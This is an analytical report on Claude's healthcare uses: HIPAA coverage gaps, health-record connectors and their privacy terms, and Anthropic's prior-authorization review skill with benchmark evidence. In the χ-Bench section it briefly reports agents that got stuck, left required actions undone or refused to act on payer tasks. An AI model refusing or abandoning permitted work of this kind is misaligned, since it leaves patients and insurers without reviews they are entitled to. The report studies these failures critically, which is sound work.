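The last hospital has enabled HIPAA, and its settings show a green checkmark. An analyst there opens Claude Code, points it at a folder of patient records on her computer, and reasonably assumes that the agreement covers her work.

The hospital's agreement with Anthropic doesn't automatically cover Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when they run on an employee's own computer. Anthropic offers a separate HIPAA configuration for these tools, but so far only to customers with an Anthropic account team. Without it, the agreement covers Claude Code only if the hospital has ZDR for that product, and it does not cover Cowork at all. The analyst can still open both tools if an administrator has made them available. If she enters PHI into one that isn't covered, her hospital is in much the same position under HIPAA as the one whose nurse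 used a Pro account, because it has given PHI to a vendor for a service outside their agreement.

Once an organization applies the configuration, its Primary Owner can't remove it. The configuration covers Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app, but not in the extensions for popular code editors, even though those extensions remain available. Users can no longer run Claude Code sessions in the cloud or control a session from a phone. Some hospitals may decide it is simpler to keep patient data out of these tools.

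### Consumers in the first announcement

On January 11 Anthropic described a wider group of users for its HIPAA-ready products than it does now. The original text of its *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, reposted by a Brazilian news site, said "healthcare providers, payers, and consumers" could use Claude for medical purposes "through HIPAA-ready products". Reports from the launch support this wording. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Increases Healthcare Focus With New Claude Program* listed providers, patients and payers as users of these products, and Bloomberg Government said consumers could use the compliant offering.

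Anthropic later replaced "consumers" with "health tech companies and startups". It added a separate sentence about tools that help individuals understand their own health data, and that sentence doesn't mention HIPAA.

The later wording is right, because Anthropic offered the personal record connections on Pro and Max, and it has never made a BAA available for those plans. A reader of the first version could have thought that HIPAA protected the blood tests she shared with Claude, and a nurse could have concluded that her own subscription was suitable for work.

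### Training on business data

In its API documentation, Anthropic promises never to use retained data for model training without the customer's "express permission". The promise applies to the API and to the cloud services where Anthropic processes the data, and it does not depend on ZDR. A hospital can therefore let Anthropic keep patients' records for 30 days without agreeing to let it train models on them.

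Under HIPAA, a covered entity may give PHI to a business associate only to help with the covered entity's own work, not for the vendor's "independent use or purposes", except for what the vendor needs for its own management and administration. Training a general model for sale to other customers looks like an independent purpose, although HHS's guidance on business associates does not cover AI training. A hospital's consent therefore might not make such training lawful. For patient records in the Enterprise app, a hospital can look for this limit in the BAA, which must state the permitted uses of PHI.

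## Connecting personal health records to Claude

HIPAA gives a patient the right to copies of most of her medical records, and she can share them with any company, so she can use them with Claude even if Anthropic has no agreement with her hospital. In January 2026, Anthropic gave its American Pro and Max subscribers four ways to share their records with Claude without uploading files. Some of these give Claude much more data than others. HIPAA usually stops applying once the data reaches Anthropic, so its protection then depends largely on Anthropic's own promises.

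### What each route sends

HealthEx (2026), a California company, says it can gather records from more than 50,000 provider organisations. Its connector lets Claude read medical records, including lab results, diagnoses, medications and doctors' notes. It is the most useful option for someone whose records are spread over several hospitals.

According to Function Health's *Claude Connector*, the connector sends Claude only the number of results inside and outside the normal range, in total and by category, and any nutrition plan the customer has made. Claude never receives individual values. In the company's example, two of a customer's 12 heart results are out of range. Claude can't tell from this whether her cholesterol is slightly high or she needs to see a doctor this week. A customer who wants a number explained has to type it in or upload the report.

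With Apple Health and Health Connect, users decide on their phones which apps may read their data. MacRumors listed movement, sleep and activity as examples of what Claude can see. Apple requires every app that asks for Health data to explain why and to have a privacy policy, according to its *Health App & Privacy*. Most of this data comes from a phone or watch and has never been in a hospital's files, so HIPAA never protected it.

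Both phone systems can also store medical records. Google lets users turn off syncing for these records by category. Apple's *Health Records & Privacy* warns that downloaded records may not show a person's complete medical history.

### The HealthEx route, step by step

The patient turns on the connector in Claude and goes to HealthEx to verify her identity. HealthEx uses the identity company CLEAR, which checks her government ID and biometrics to the federal standard Identity Assurance Level 2. A company that fetches records on patients' behalf has to make this check before it can use the national exchange network. eHealth Exchange (2023), one of the networks involved, requires the check to cover at least the person's name, date of birth and address.

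She then consents to having her records retrieved and to Claude using them. According to Devarajan's *HealthEx Connector Guide*, the consent lasts at most one year, and she can withdraw it sooner.

HealthEx first searches for a patient's records through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a government-backed system that links large health information networks under one set of rules. HealthEx sends a query to one network, which passes it to the others, and providers that recognise the patient return her records. 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that also uses HealthEx, describes a second method for providers that TEFCA doesn't yet reach. The patient logs in to the provider's patient portal, and HealthEx or its partner Fasten Health downloads the record through an interface built for apps that patients choose.

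HealthEx combines the copies into one record. When the patient asks Claude about her cholesterol, Claude can call `get_lab_results`, one of nine tools listed in *HealthEx*, Anthropic's directory entry for the connector. Other tools cover medications, allergies, vaccinations and diagnoses, and `search_health_data` searches the record.

| Stage | Data that moves | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Government ID and biometrics | The patient | CLEAR |
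| Search | Identifying details, such as name and date of birth | HealthEx | TEFCA networks and their providers |
| Retrieval | A copy of the medical record | Providers | HealthEx, sometimes through Fasten |
| Question | The name of a tool and any search words | Anthropic | HealthEx |
| Reply | The requested part of the record | HealthEx | Anthropic |

Anthropic holds less of the record than HealthEx does and doesn't receive the biometrics. HealthEx doesn't need to see the whole chat, but it could infer what a patient is worried about from a search for "biopsy", for instance.

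The system was still new when Anthropic launched the connection. In August 2025 John Blair, who runs one of the TEFCA networks, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors made several million requests for records a day, while patients made only "a couple a day". HealthEx (2025) announced in September that it could retrieve records through TEFCA from providers that use Epic, a leading hospital record system. Yet in *Claude Healthcare quick impressions*, a January account, the user evestel describes logging in separately to two hospital groups that use Epic, meeting repeated timeouts and once having to click through 16 prompts. This is only one person's experience in the first days of a beta, but it was much less smooth than the setup in "minutes" that HealthEx had advertised.

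### What an incomplete record leaves out

Some records are missing from HealthEx. The user in that January test was missing several years of lab results because their family doctor's record system, Medent, was not connected. 23andMe lists other causes, including a provider that hasn't joined TEFCA, a delay after a recent visit, and a record under a former name, such as a maiden name.

Claude then reads only part of what HealthEx has found. Amol Avasare, a product lead at Anthropic, told Kahn that Claude requests the categories most likely to matter for a question and can ask the user whether to look further back. This limits how much data leaves HealthEx, and Claude doesn't have to read decades of notes to answer a question about one test. But Claude has to guess what is relevant before it has seen the record.

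Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee. Her last blood test showed poor kidney function, which is a reason to avoid it. If Claude checks only her medications and allergies, it will find no problem and miss the test result unless it also calls `get_lab_results`. Even if Claude searches every category, it may receive an empty allergy list when she is allergic to penicillin, because the hospital that recorded the allergy isn't connected.

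The record may also be out of date. Devarajan says that users have to request updates themselves, but 23andMe tells its customers that records can refresh automatically while their consent is active, so the arrangement may differ between partners. A patient can check this by asking Claude which categories it read and the date of the newest entry, and can tell it about any doctor whose records are missing.

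### Anthropic's promises and its privacy policy

In its announcement, Anthropic promised that users would have to opt in, could choose what to share, and could disconnect at any time, and that it would not train models on their personal health data. The detailed terms are in its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, which took effect on January 12.

The policy is consistent with the promises on consent and disconnection. Users choose whether to connect an app and can revoke their consent in Claude's settings. Their control over which data to share depends on the company that provides the app. HealthEx lets them select categories such as medications or notes, while Function asks for three fixed permissions.

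The policy lets Anthropic use health data to run the connection, to prevent abuse and meet legal duties, and "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. These uses probably include counting how many users ask about cholesterol, but they don't include training a model on one person's chart. However, the policy doesn't define "aggregated", and Anthropic could improve its services in many ways, so the clause leaves it more room than the training promise in its announcement suggested.

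Neowin objected in January that Anthropic hadn't specified whether it would process health data for purposes such as safety monitoring or legal compliance. The policy addresses much of this, since it lists fraud and abuse prevention and legal obligations, but it doesn't mention debugging.

Since Anthropic (2025) changed its consumer terms, users have had to choose whether to allow training on their chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a user allows it, Anthropic still excludes "raw content" from connectors but may include data copied directly into the conversation. This leaves it unclear whether Anthropic may train on Claude's own reply, which may repeat a lab result word for word. Devarajan says that Anthropic turns training off for responses that use HealthEx, and Neowin reported the same for health conversations generally. If they are right, the reply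 is excluded too.

An uploaded file has no such clear protection, because under the general rules Anthropic can train on the contents of a chat if the user has allowed it. When the connector failed to find the Medent results, the January user exported them and gave them to Claude, which charted three years of cholesterol readings within seconds. Anyone who does the same can keep the records out of training by turning the training setting off first or using an incognito chat.

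Even with the setting off, Anthropic may train on a chat in two cases. If its safety systems flag the chat, Anthropic may use it to train the models that detect misuse. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, though again without the raw connector content. Health results quoted in Claude's answers can still be included, so patients who want to keep them private may prefer not to rate those answers.

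### Chats, memory and deletion

HealthEx and Dataconomy (2026) both reported that connected health data stays out of Claude's memory, the details it carries from one chat to the next. Claude can fetch the data again, however, so the exclusion provides less separation between chats than it seems to. According to Function's customer guide, Claude can access the authorised information from any conversation once connected.

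The chats themselves remain in the user's history until she deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* promises to remove a deleted chat from the history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days. The exceptions are long:

- up to two years for a chat that the safety systems flag as breaking the rules, and seven years for the scores they assign to it;
- up to five years, without identifying details, for chats that the user has allowed Anthropic to train on;
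- five years for data connected with feedback;
- as long as the law, a dispute or the enforcement of its rules requires.

Disconnecting HealthEx from Claude stops new requests, but it doesn't delete HealthEx's copy of the record or the chats in which Claude has already quoted it. A patient who wants to remove everything has to disconnect the service, delete the chats and then delete her HealthEx account, though the hospital will still keep its original.

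### Two copies under different laws

After a patient shares a blood test with Claude, HIPAA still restricts what the hospital does with its copy, but usually not what Anthropic does with the shared copy, because Anthropic is acting for the patient and not for the hospital. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, a guide from a company that also connects health records to apps, makes the same distinction between data in the health system and data that people share with AI tools.

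HealthEx may be a business associate under HIPAA when it works for a hospital or insurer, but it normally isn't one when it fetches records for an individual. The company advertises encryption that meets HIPAA's standard, but a company can meet that standard without being subject to the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has two main powers over such companies. It can act against deceptive practices, so it could bring a case if Anthropic trained models on connected records after promising not to. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to notify the FTC and the people affected when someone obtains their data without permission. The rule covers unauthorised sharing by the company as well as theft. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC accused the prescription-discount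 company GoodRx of giving users' health information to advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. HealthEx closely fits the rule's description of a company that draws an individual's health records from several sources, but it is less clear whether Claude does.

State laws add rights that depend on where the patient lives. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before it collects health data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the person has asked for. The act also gives people the right to have their data deleted and to sue over violations. Anthropic wrote its health data policy for residents of Washington and of states with similar laws. The *Privacy Policy* of Doctronic, another health AI company, also names a Nevada law. Anthropic offers its deletion tools to everyone, but a patient in a state without such a law may have no right she can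 enforce herself if the tools fail.

### Objections and the companies' replies

The most common objection is that patients move their records out of HIPAA's protection without realising it. Fierce Healthcare's 2025 report on HealthEx raised this concern about health apps. It also gave the industry's reply that TEFCA's common agreement imposes privacy and security terms on every company that joins, including those that HIPAA doesn't cover. Blair added that members need a security certification called HITRUST and have to renew the assessment every year.

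The TEFCA terms cover HealthEx's handling of the data well, but they bind the companies that take part in TEFCA. Anthropic receives the data afterwards, at the patient's request, so it probably doesn't have the same obligations unless it has agreed to similar terms. NiaHealth, which offers its own connector for Claude and ChatGPT, tells customers that its privacy policy and security controls stop applying once the data reaches either one.

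Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* raised different questions, about how people give consent, how anyone can audit access, and what happens to the summaries Claude writes. HealthEx best answers the question about auditing, because it shows patients a log of when they viewed or shared their records. Nobody can track summaries in the same way, and if a patient emails one to her sister, neither HealthEx's controls nor Anthropic's will apply to it.

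Anthropic also disclaims some responsibility for the connectors, warning in the HealthEx directory entry that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they will work as intended or stay the same. This notice is standard, but it fits poorly with the announcement's description of the integrations as "private by design".

### A subpoena

A woman sues a driver who injured her back, and the driver's lawyer wants to know whether she had back pain before the accident. If the lawyer subpoenas her hospital records without a judge's order, HIPAA requires the hospital to get assurance, before it hands them over, that the lawyer has made a reasonable effort to notify her or has sought a court order limiting how the records can be used.

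That safeguard doesn't apply to her chats with Claude. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to disclose personal data in litigation when the law required it, and to government authorities. The lawyer may not need to approach Anthropic, because a court can order the woman to produce relevant chats herself. If she deletes them after the dispute begins, she could be accused of destroying evidence. Any privilege that covers her conversations with her doctor may not extend to her chats with Claude.

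HealthEx could receive a subpoena too. Flexpa, which also retrieves records for patients, warns users that a court order, subpoena or warrant may force it to disclose information about reproductive or gender-affirming care, even when the demand comes from another state. A patient who had such care in a state that protects it has reason to consider this before making another copy of the records.

### A breach at the connector company

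Attackers who broke into HealthEx and copied its stored records could get far more than Claude ever received. If a patient had let Claude read only her medications, the attackers could still get her psychiatric notes, because her choice limited what HealthEx sent to Claude, not what HealthEx had collected. The same applies to Function, which holds the individual lab values that it withholds from Claude.

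HealthEx would probably have to notify her under the FTC's rule, and it might have further duties under state law and its TEFCA agreement. Her hospital would have no HIPAA breach to report if it had sent the records properly and its own systems were safe. Anthropic could disconnect HealthEx from Claude, but that wouldn't retrieve the stolen data. Her best protection is to delete her HealthEx account if she no longer uses it.

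### A shared family phone

CLEAR checks a user's identity when they connect their health records, but the connection then belongs to the Claude account, and Claude can't tell who is using it. If a couple share a phone with one Claude account and the wife has connected her records, her husband may well get her list when he asks, "What medications am I taking?"

The wife may have lost her privacy even though no company has broken its promises and HIPAA doesn't apply to what a husband reads on a family phone. Her old chats are in the history, and one of them might mention a pregnancy test or an antidepressant. Sharing an account is also medically risky, because Claude could use her allergies and test results to answer his question about a new drug. Separate accounts would solve both problems. If the couple want to keep sharing one, the wife should disconnect her records and delete the relevant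 chats.

### Changes during 2026

HealthEx has changed more than the other connections. On July 27 it introduced HealthEx Wallet, a web app that combines users' records into one timeline and shows every app they have connected. *HealthEx Unveils TEFCA-Accredited HealthEx Wallet & Partners with Sharecare* (Pennic, 2026) reported that users could revoke an app's access with one tap. HealthEx first offered the wallet to partner companies and people on a Medicare waiting list. Healthcare Innovation's *HealthEx Expands Consumer Health Record Access with Wallet, Sharecare Integration* adds that patients can generate a QR code to share their history with a clinic.

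Pennic expected data from wearable devices later in the year, while Healthcare Innovation described wearable data and sharing with family members only as things HealthEx would consider. Function's guide still lists only its first version, from January.

Anthropic revised its general privacy policy, effective July 8. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes, the new version describes more fully how the company uses chats for training and adds a category of biometric data for checking users' age and identity. Patients who read the policy in January may want to reread it.

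In September HealthEx opened the same records to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reported that users can choose which health systems and visits to include, and that Muse must ask before it drafts a message to a doctor or sets a refill reminder. Users whose records are already in the Wallet can connect Muse with a single authorisation, without repeating the logins that made the January setup tedious. This also makes it much easier for them to give another company a copy of their medical history.

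## Prior authorization: proposing a decision and making one

A payer's decision to approve, deny or pend a request is called a determination. Anthropic announced in January that Claude could check a patient's records against the payer's rules and then "propose a determination" for the payer to review. The proposal has no effect until somebody at the payer accepts it. Anthropic's sample skill keeps the proposal separate from the determination, but a payer can edit the skill's files to bring the two much closer together.

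### Why approval takes so long

Medicare Advantage plans alone decide about 145,000 prior authorization requests a day, according to *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide from AcademyHealth, an association of health-policy researchers. Comparing the patient's chart with the plan's rule takes time for each request, and some of the paperwork still goes by fax.

In an American Medical Association survey, doctors reported 39 prior authorization requests per physician per week, which took 13 hours of their own and their staff's time. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) adds that 40% of physicians have hired staff who work only on these requests. These figures come from doctors, who mostly dislike prior authorization, so the numbers may be somewhat high.

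The best evidence on delay comes from cancer care. In a study that AcademyHealth describes, Kyle and Keating followed Medicare patients who were already stable on a cancer drug when their plan began to require authorization for it. Compared with similar patients in other plans, these patients got their next refill about ten days later on average, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high.

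Denial rates vary widely by service. The overall rate in Medicare Advantage was 7.7% in 2024, but in June 2026 the health department's inspector general reported rates of 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. In a 2022 audit, the inspector general found that 13% of the denied requests it examined had met Medicare's coverage rules. AcademyHealth considers that figure a better guide to wrong denials than the high success rate of appeals, because the auditors drew a random sample. If the share was the same in 2024, Medicare Advantage plans wrongly refused about half a million requests. Commercial insurers report almost nothing, so nobody can make the same estimate for them.

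### How the sample skill works

According to Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude*, a short tutorial, the skill is for payers' clinical reviewers. The instructions for the first stage, *Subskill 1*, cover everything up to the recommendation and the audit file, and a second stage covers the decision and the letter:

1. Claude collects the request form, clinical notes, scan reports and laboratory results. It records the patient's details, the requested service, the codes and the ordering provider's number.
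2. It looks up the provider, the diagnosis codes and the Medicare coverage policy through the three healthcare connectors. It checks procedure codes on CMS's fee-schedule website, because no connector covers them.
3. It extracts the clinical facts, such as the diagnosis, test results, earlier treatments and their outcomes.
4. It opens the policy, separates it into criteria and marks each one MET, NOT_MET or INSUFFICIENT, with the supporting evidence and a confidence score.
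5. It reads a file of decision rules, called the rubric, and recommends a determination.
6. It writes an audit file that sets out the policy, the evidence for each criterion, the sources it consulted and any missing documents.
7. A reviewer confirms the recommendation or overrides it.
8. Claude drafts the letter to the provider. An approval letter has an authorization number and dates, a denial letter has the reasons and appeal rights, and a pend letter lists the missing documents and a deadline.

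Some of these steps need work before a payer could rely on them. The skill has Claude open local Medicare policies with the tool `cms_lcd_details`, which the CMS connector may not have, and without the policy Claude has no reliable criteria to match. The skill also has Claude compare the patient's diagnosis with the policy's list of covered diagnoses only after making a recommendation, and the rubric has no rule for a valid diagnosis that isn't on the list. Claude could therefore recommend approval for a condition the policy doesn't cover, unless it had already treated the list as one of the criteria.

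The confidence scores are Claude's own estimates, and Anthropic provides no evidence that facts scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. Claude warns the reviewer if the average score for the extracted facts falls below 60%.

The audit file's heading labels it an AI-assisted draft and includes a warning that it reflects only Medicare's policies. Claude writes the file before the reviewer decides, so if the reviewer overrides Claude's recommendation, the payer should check that the file doesn't still record it as the outcome.

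### A request with one missing document

Suppose the 70-year-old woman's plan receives the request for her knee replacement. The plan's policy, which is invented but mostly resembles Medicare's requirements, has four criteria. The surgeon's office has sent an X-ray report, a blood test and the notes from her last visit.

| Criterion | Evidence in the request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A scan shows advanced joint damage | The X-ray report describes bone touching bone | MET |
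| Pain limits daily activities or sleep | The notes say that pain wakes her most nights and she can't climb stairs | MET |
| She has tried at least three months of treatment without surgery | The notes say "failed conservative therapy", with no drugs, dates or physiotherapy records | INSUFFICIENT |
| She has no active infection in the knee | The examination and blood test show no sign of one | MET |

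Claude then applies the *Prior Authorization Decision Rubric* in a fixed order. The provider is in the registry and the procedure and diagnosis codes are valid, so the request passes the first two checks. Under the third, Claude recommends approval only if every required criterion is MET, and pends the request if any is NOT_MET or INSUFFICIENT. One criterion is INSUFFICIENT, so Claude recommends "pending". The rubric doesn't weigh the criteria against each other, so strong evidence of joint damage can't make up for the missing treatment history.

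If the reviewer agrees, the letter goes to the office with a request for the drug names, the dates and the physiotherapy notes. The office sends records of 14 weeks of physiotherapy and an anti-inflammatory drug. The reviewer then changes the recommendation to approval, which the rubric allows once the documents are sufficient. If Claude noticed the missing information within minutes, it probably helped this patient, because a human reviewer might not have opened the file for days.

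Now suppose the notes show that she had two weeks of physiotherapy and no drugs. The third criterion is NOT_MET, because the record shows that she hasn't had the required treatment. Under the rubric, the default recommendation is still "pending", with a request for more documentation, although none exists. This protects her from an automatic denial, but it doesn't get her the operation, and she can't appeal until the plan issues a denial. A reviewer who sees the problem can override that recommendation and deny the request, with a clinical justification.

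A payer can switch the rubric to a strict mode by changing a few words in the file. Claude then recommends denial for an unverified provider, an invalid code or a criterion that is NOT_MET, while a criterion that is INSUFFICIENT still leads to a pend. Whether a patient's request is pended or denied can therefore depend on whether Claude reads a vague note as missing evidence or as evidence that she doesn't meet the criterion. The rubric's list of permitted overrides covers only "pending" and "approve" decisions, so a payer that turns on denials should add a rule for reversing them.

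### Automatic denial in one file but not in another

The skill's files contradict each other on whether Claude recommends denials. The main file of Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill* summarises the policy as "Automatic DENY" for an unverified provider, an invalid code or an unmet criterion. The README, also called *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, says that by default Claude recommends only approving or pending a request and "never recommends DENY". The rubric matches the README.

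The rubric is probably the later version. According to the main file, it contains a matrix of strict and lenient policies, pseudocode and several examples of customisation, but the published rubric is a short table followed by the words "Simple lenient approach." Anthropic seems to have simplified the rubric without updating the summary. The README also omits the main file's claims about speed and adds warnings about human review, apparently because someone was revising the skill to make it more cautious.

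The public copies don't date each file, so this order is an inference. Vibe Index's *prior-auth-review-skill*, a directory listing, gives January 16, 2026 as the skill's last update, while SourcePulse's *healthcare by anthropics* indicates that the whole repository last changed around March. A copy of Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill* in the SkillsCat registry still had the strict summary in July. Both versions therefore probably remain in the repository, and a payer that installs the skill would get both.

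In normal use the lenient rules should apply, because the skill's instructions require Claude to read the rubric before recommending anything and to avoid "outdated/hardcoded decision logic". But Claude reads the main file first, and that file also includes a sample message to the user saying that a failed provider lookup will lead to automatic denial. Claude could follow the wrong instruction. A payer should delete the old summary and the sample message, then test the skill with a request that clearly fails a criterion.

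### The targets for speed and automatic approval

According to the main file, the skill will reduce review time "from 30-60 minutes to under 5 minutes" and enable automatic approval of 40–60% of clear-cut cases. Neither the file nor Anthropic's tutorial mentions tests for either figure, so both are best read as the skill author's targets.

The time target doesn't quite match the estimates in the rest of the file, which are three to four minutes for the first stage and one to two for the second. These add up to four to six minutes, apparently without the time a nurse needs to check the evidence. The second target applies only to clear-cut cases. If half of a payer's requests were clear-cut, meeting it would mean automatically approving 20–30% of all requests.

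Automatic approval also conflicts with the README, which says that no decision is final "without human action". A payer would need to change the skill to drop that requirement for approvals. Doing so might be reasonable, since a wrong approval costs the payer money but doesn't deny a patient care.

### How well models judge coverage criteria

The knee request depends on Claude noticing that something is missing. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this skill in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*. They took South Korea's coverage rules for 74 drug treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, and wrote three invented cases for each. In the first case the patient met every condition, in the second she clearly failed at least one, and the third left out information needed for a decision. For example, the rules cover topotecan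 for recurrent cervical cancer as a second treatment. If the case doesn't say whether topotecan would be the patient's second treatment, the correct answer is "undeterminable".

The researchers gave the official rules to six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models recognised 93–99% of the eligible cases and 86–97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45–70% of the undeterminable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got 42 of the 74 undeterminable cases right and called 31 of them eligible. In the terms of Anthropic's skill, it would have approved about two in five of the requests it should have pended.

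The models gave 235 wrong answers. In 196 of them, the model filled in missing information with an assumption. In another 20 it misapplied a condition, for instance by adding a restriction that wasn't in the rules, and in 19 it gave an uncertain answer when the case had a clear one. The models made assumptions much more often when the rules were long and complicated. For uterine cancer, where some treatments had up to 11 conditions, they recognised only 16.7% of the undeterminable cases. They often missed conditions in footnotes and subheadings.

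Anthropic's skill is meant to prevent this by having Claude assess each criterion separately and cite specific evidence before marking it as MET. That is sensible, but when Seo and colleagues told the models to check each condition step by step, accuracy didn't change significantly. When the researchers converted the rules from PDF to plain text, the accuracy of the two Claude models fell by more than ten percentage points. The skill could have the same problem if a connector delivers a policy without its original layout.

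The study is a limited guide to American prior authorization because its cases were tidy lists of facts, which are easier to read than a real chart, and no human reviewers took the same test. The errors mostly favoured the patient, at least at first. In the knee case, Claude would accept "failed conservative therapy" as proof of three months' treatment and recommend approval. The patient would get her operation sooner, but an auditor might later object to the missing records.

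A model that judges criteria well must still complete the rest of the review. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated health system with 20 apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The company Actava AI led the work, with co-authors from several universities. In the 25 payer tasks, an agent had to take in a request, check the policy, pass the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a determination. The agent passed a task only if it met every requirement.

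Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, did best on these tasks, passing 41.3% of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 17.3%. Opus 4.6 was consistent. It solved ten of the 25 tasks on all three attempts, failed 14 on all three, and had mixed results on one. A payer therefore couldn't catch most of its mistakes by running each request again and comparing the answers.

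Chen and colleagues also classified the failures across all the agents and all types of task, which included preparing requests for providers and managing patients' care:

| Type of failure | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or procedural judgement | 35.4% |
| Never completed a required action | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, got stuck or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Broke a policy, mostly by misreading its text | 13.2% |
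| Errors in using tools | 10.7% |
| Fault in the surrounding software | 1.0% |
| Invented information | 0.8% |

The agent rarely invented facts here, though that is the best-known fault of language models. More often it drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence, or did most of the work but never issued a decision.

Two of the experiments are relevant to how a payer should use Anthropic's skill. When the researchers removed the handbook's workflow instructions, GPT-5.5's pass rate on payer tasks fell from 32% to 17.3%, which suggests that written procedures of this kind help. When they gave an agent all 25 payer tasks in one session, the pass rate fell to 2.7% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for Opus 4.7, because the agents opened many cases and finished few. A payer should therefore start a new session for each request.

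The researchers then had one AI agent submit requests for a provider and another review them for a payer. The provider agent had passed 30.4% of the 23 tasks on its own, but the two agents together passed none. In most tasks, the case never reached a final decision by the payer's medical director.

These tests used models from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer ones that may score much higher. The weak result for Opus 4.7 is a reason to test each new model before switching to it.

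The results are better on the provider's side. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* describes a tool that checks a patient's chart against the payer's criteria for one of a few expensive drugs. In tests on 83 past cases, it reached the right overall answer every time and made seven errors in 970 criteria. However, when the tool made an error, the team adjusted its instructions or data and retested the same case, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. Duke began using it for one drug on January 12, 2026.

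Models also write good request letters. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models scored above 97% on average across 45 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 11.98 points out of 12. The researchers found no invented clinical facts, but the letters needed six kinds of administrative content from other data sources.

The gap between these results and the payer benchmarks is probably due more to the tasks than to who performs them. Duke's tool handles one drug at a time, using criteria that staff have prepared in advance. A payer could use Anthropic's skill the same way by starting with a few common procedures and writing out the criteria for each.

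### Deadlines and limits on automated denial

The federal deadlines of 72 hours and seven days apply to Medicaid managed care plans as well as Medicare Advantage, and CMS has proposed similar requirements for drugs. In July, a House committee unanimously passed a bill to write the requirements for Medicare Advantage into law. According to AcademyHealth, nobody has yet evaluated the deadlines' effects. The deadlines regulate only speed, so a plan can comply by denying the same requests faster.

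CMS's 2024 interoperability rule requires these plans to offer a prior authorization interface based on FHIR by January 1, 2027. Providers will be able to use it from their record systems to check whether a treatment needs approval and which documents the plan wants, send the request, and receive the answer. For the knee patient, the surgeon's office could learn before submitting anything that the plan wants physiotherapy notes, which would prevent the pend without any AI. The plan would still have to judge the evidence.

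CMS also requires Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) explains that an algorithm may assist with such a decision but may not replace it, and gives an example of how a plan could overlook those circumstances. A diagnostic model assigns a 70% probability to two mild causes of a patient's symptoms, acid reflux and muscle pain, and the request includes codes only for those two. An automated rule that reads only the codes has no information about the other 30%, which includes the dangerous causes. Anthropic's skill also reads the clinical notes, so it can take the uncertainty into account if the doctor has recorded it there.

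IntuitionLabs reports that California requires a licensed physician or another qualified provider to make the final determination on medical necessity. The sample skill's default fits this rule well, because Claude never recommends a denial and a person has to confirm every recommendation. Strict mode could also be lawful if a qualified clinician really assesses each proposed denial. But the README specifies only "appropriate professionals", and nothing in the published workflow checks the reviewer's licence, so a payer could break the rule by letting an unlicensed clerk confirm denials.

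Some states try to reduce the amount of review instead. Texas exempts doctors from prior authorization for services where insurers nearly always approve their requests, but only 3% of providers had qualified after three years.

The federal government is also extending prior authorization to patients who rarely faced it before. In January 2026 CMS launched WISeR, a six-state pilot of AI-assisted review for selected services in traditional Medicare. Licensed clinicians make any decision to deny. The pilot covers skin substitutes, a kind of wound covering. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted these products, spent about 93% less on them for similar patients.

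### Whether cheaper review leads to more review

Anthropic argues that faster reviews will let patients "get life saving care more quickly". That is plausible when a request meets the rules and is waiting to be read, or when it lacks a document the doctor's office could easily supply. In the cancer study, even a ten-day delay came with a large rise in the number of patients who stopped treatment. Faster review could also free nurses to spend longer on difficult cases.

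The main objection is that insurers will review more treatments once each review costs less. Suppose a nurse's review costs an insurer $40 and reviewing one type of scan saves it $25 on average. The insurer then has no financial reason to require authorization for that scan, but it would have one if AI reduced the cost of a review to $10. The figures are invented, but $10 isn't unrealistic, since Opus 4.6 cost Chen and colleagues $6.47 per attempt on average.

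Patients and doctors would then bear burdens that the insurer's calculation leaves out. AcademyHealth reports that the largest effect of prior authorization comes from requests that doctors never submit, because they expect a denial or don't have time. In the strongest study of Medicare drug plans, by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, restrictions on a drug saved about $96 per patient per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. But about half of the patients kept off a restricted drug took no drug at all, and nobody knows how many of them needed one.

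Some evidence also suggests that how insurers organise reviews affects the outcome. The inspector general found that plans using outside contractors denied more requests than plans that reviewed requests themselves. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes an increase in reports of AI-assisted "blanket denials", particularly in Medicare Advantage. Neither finding shows that a tool like Anthropic's, which proposes no denials by default, would have the same effect.

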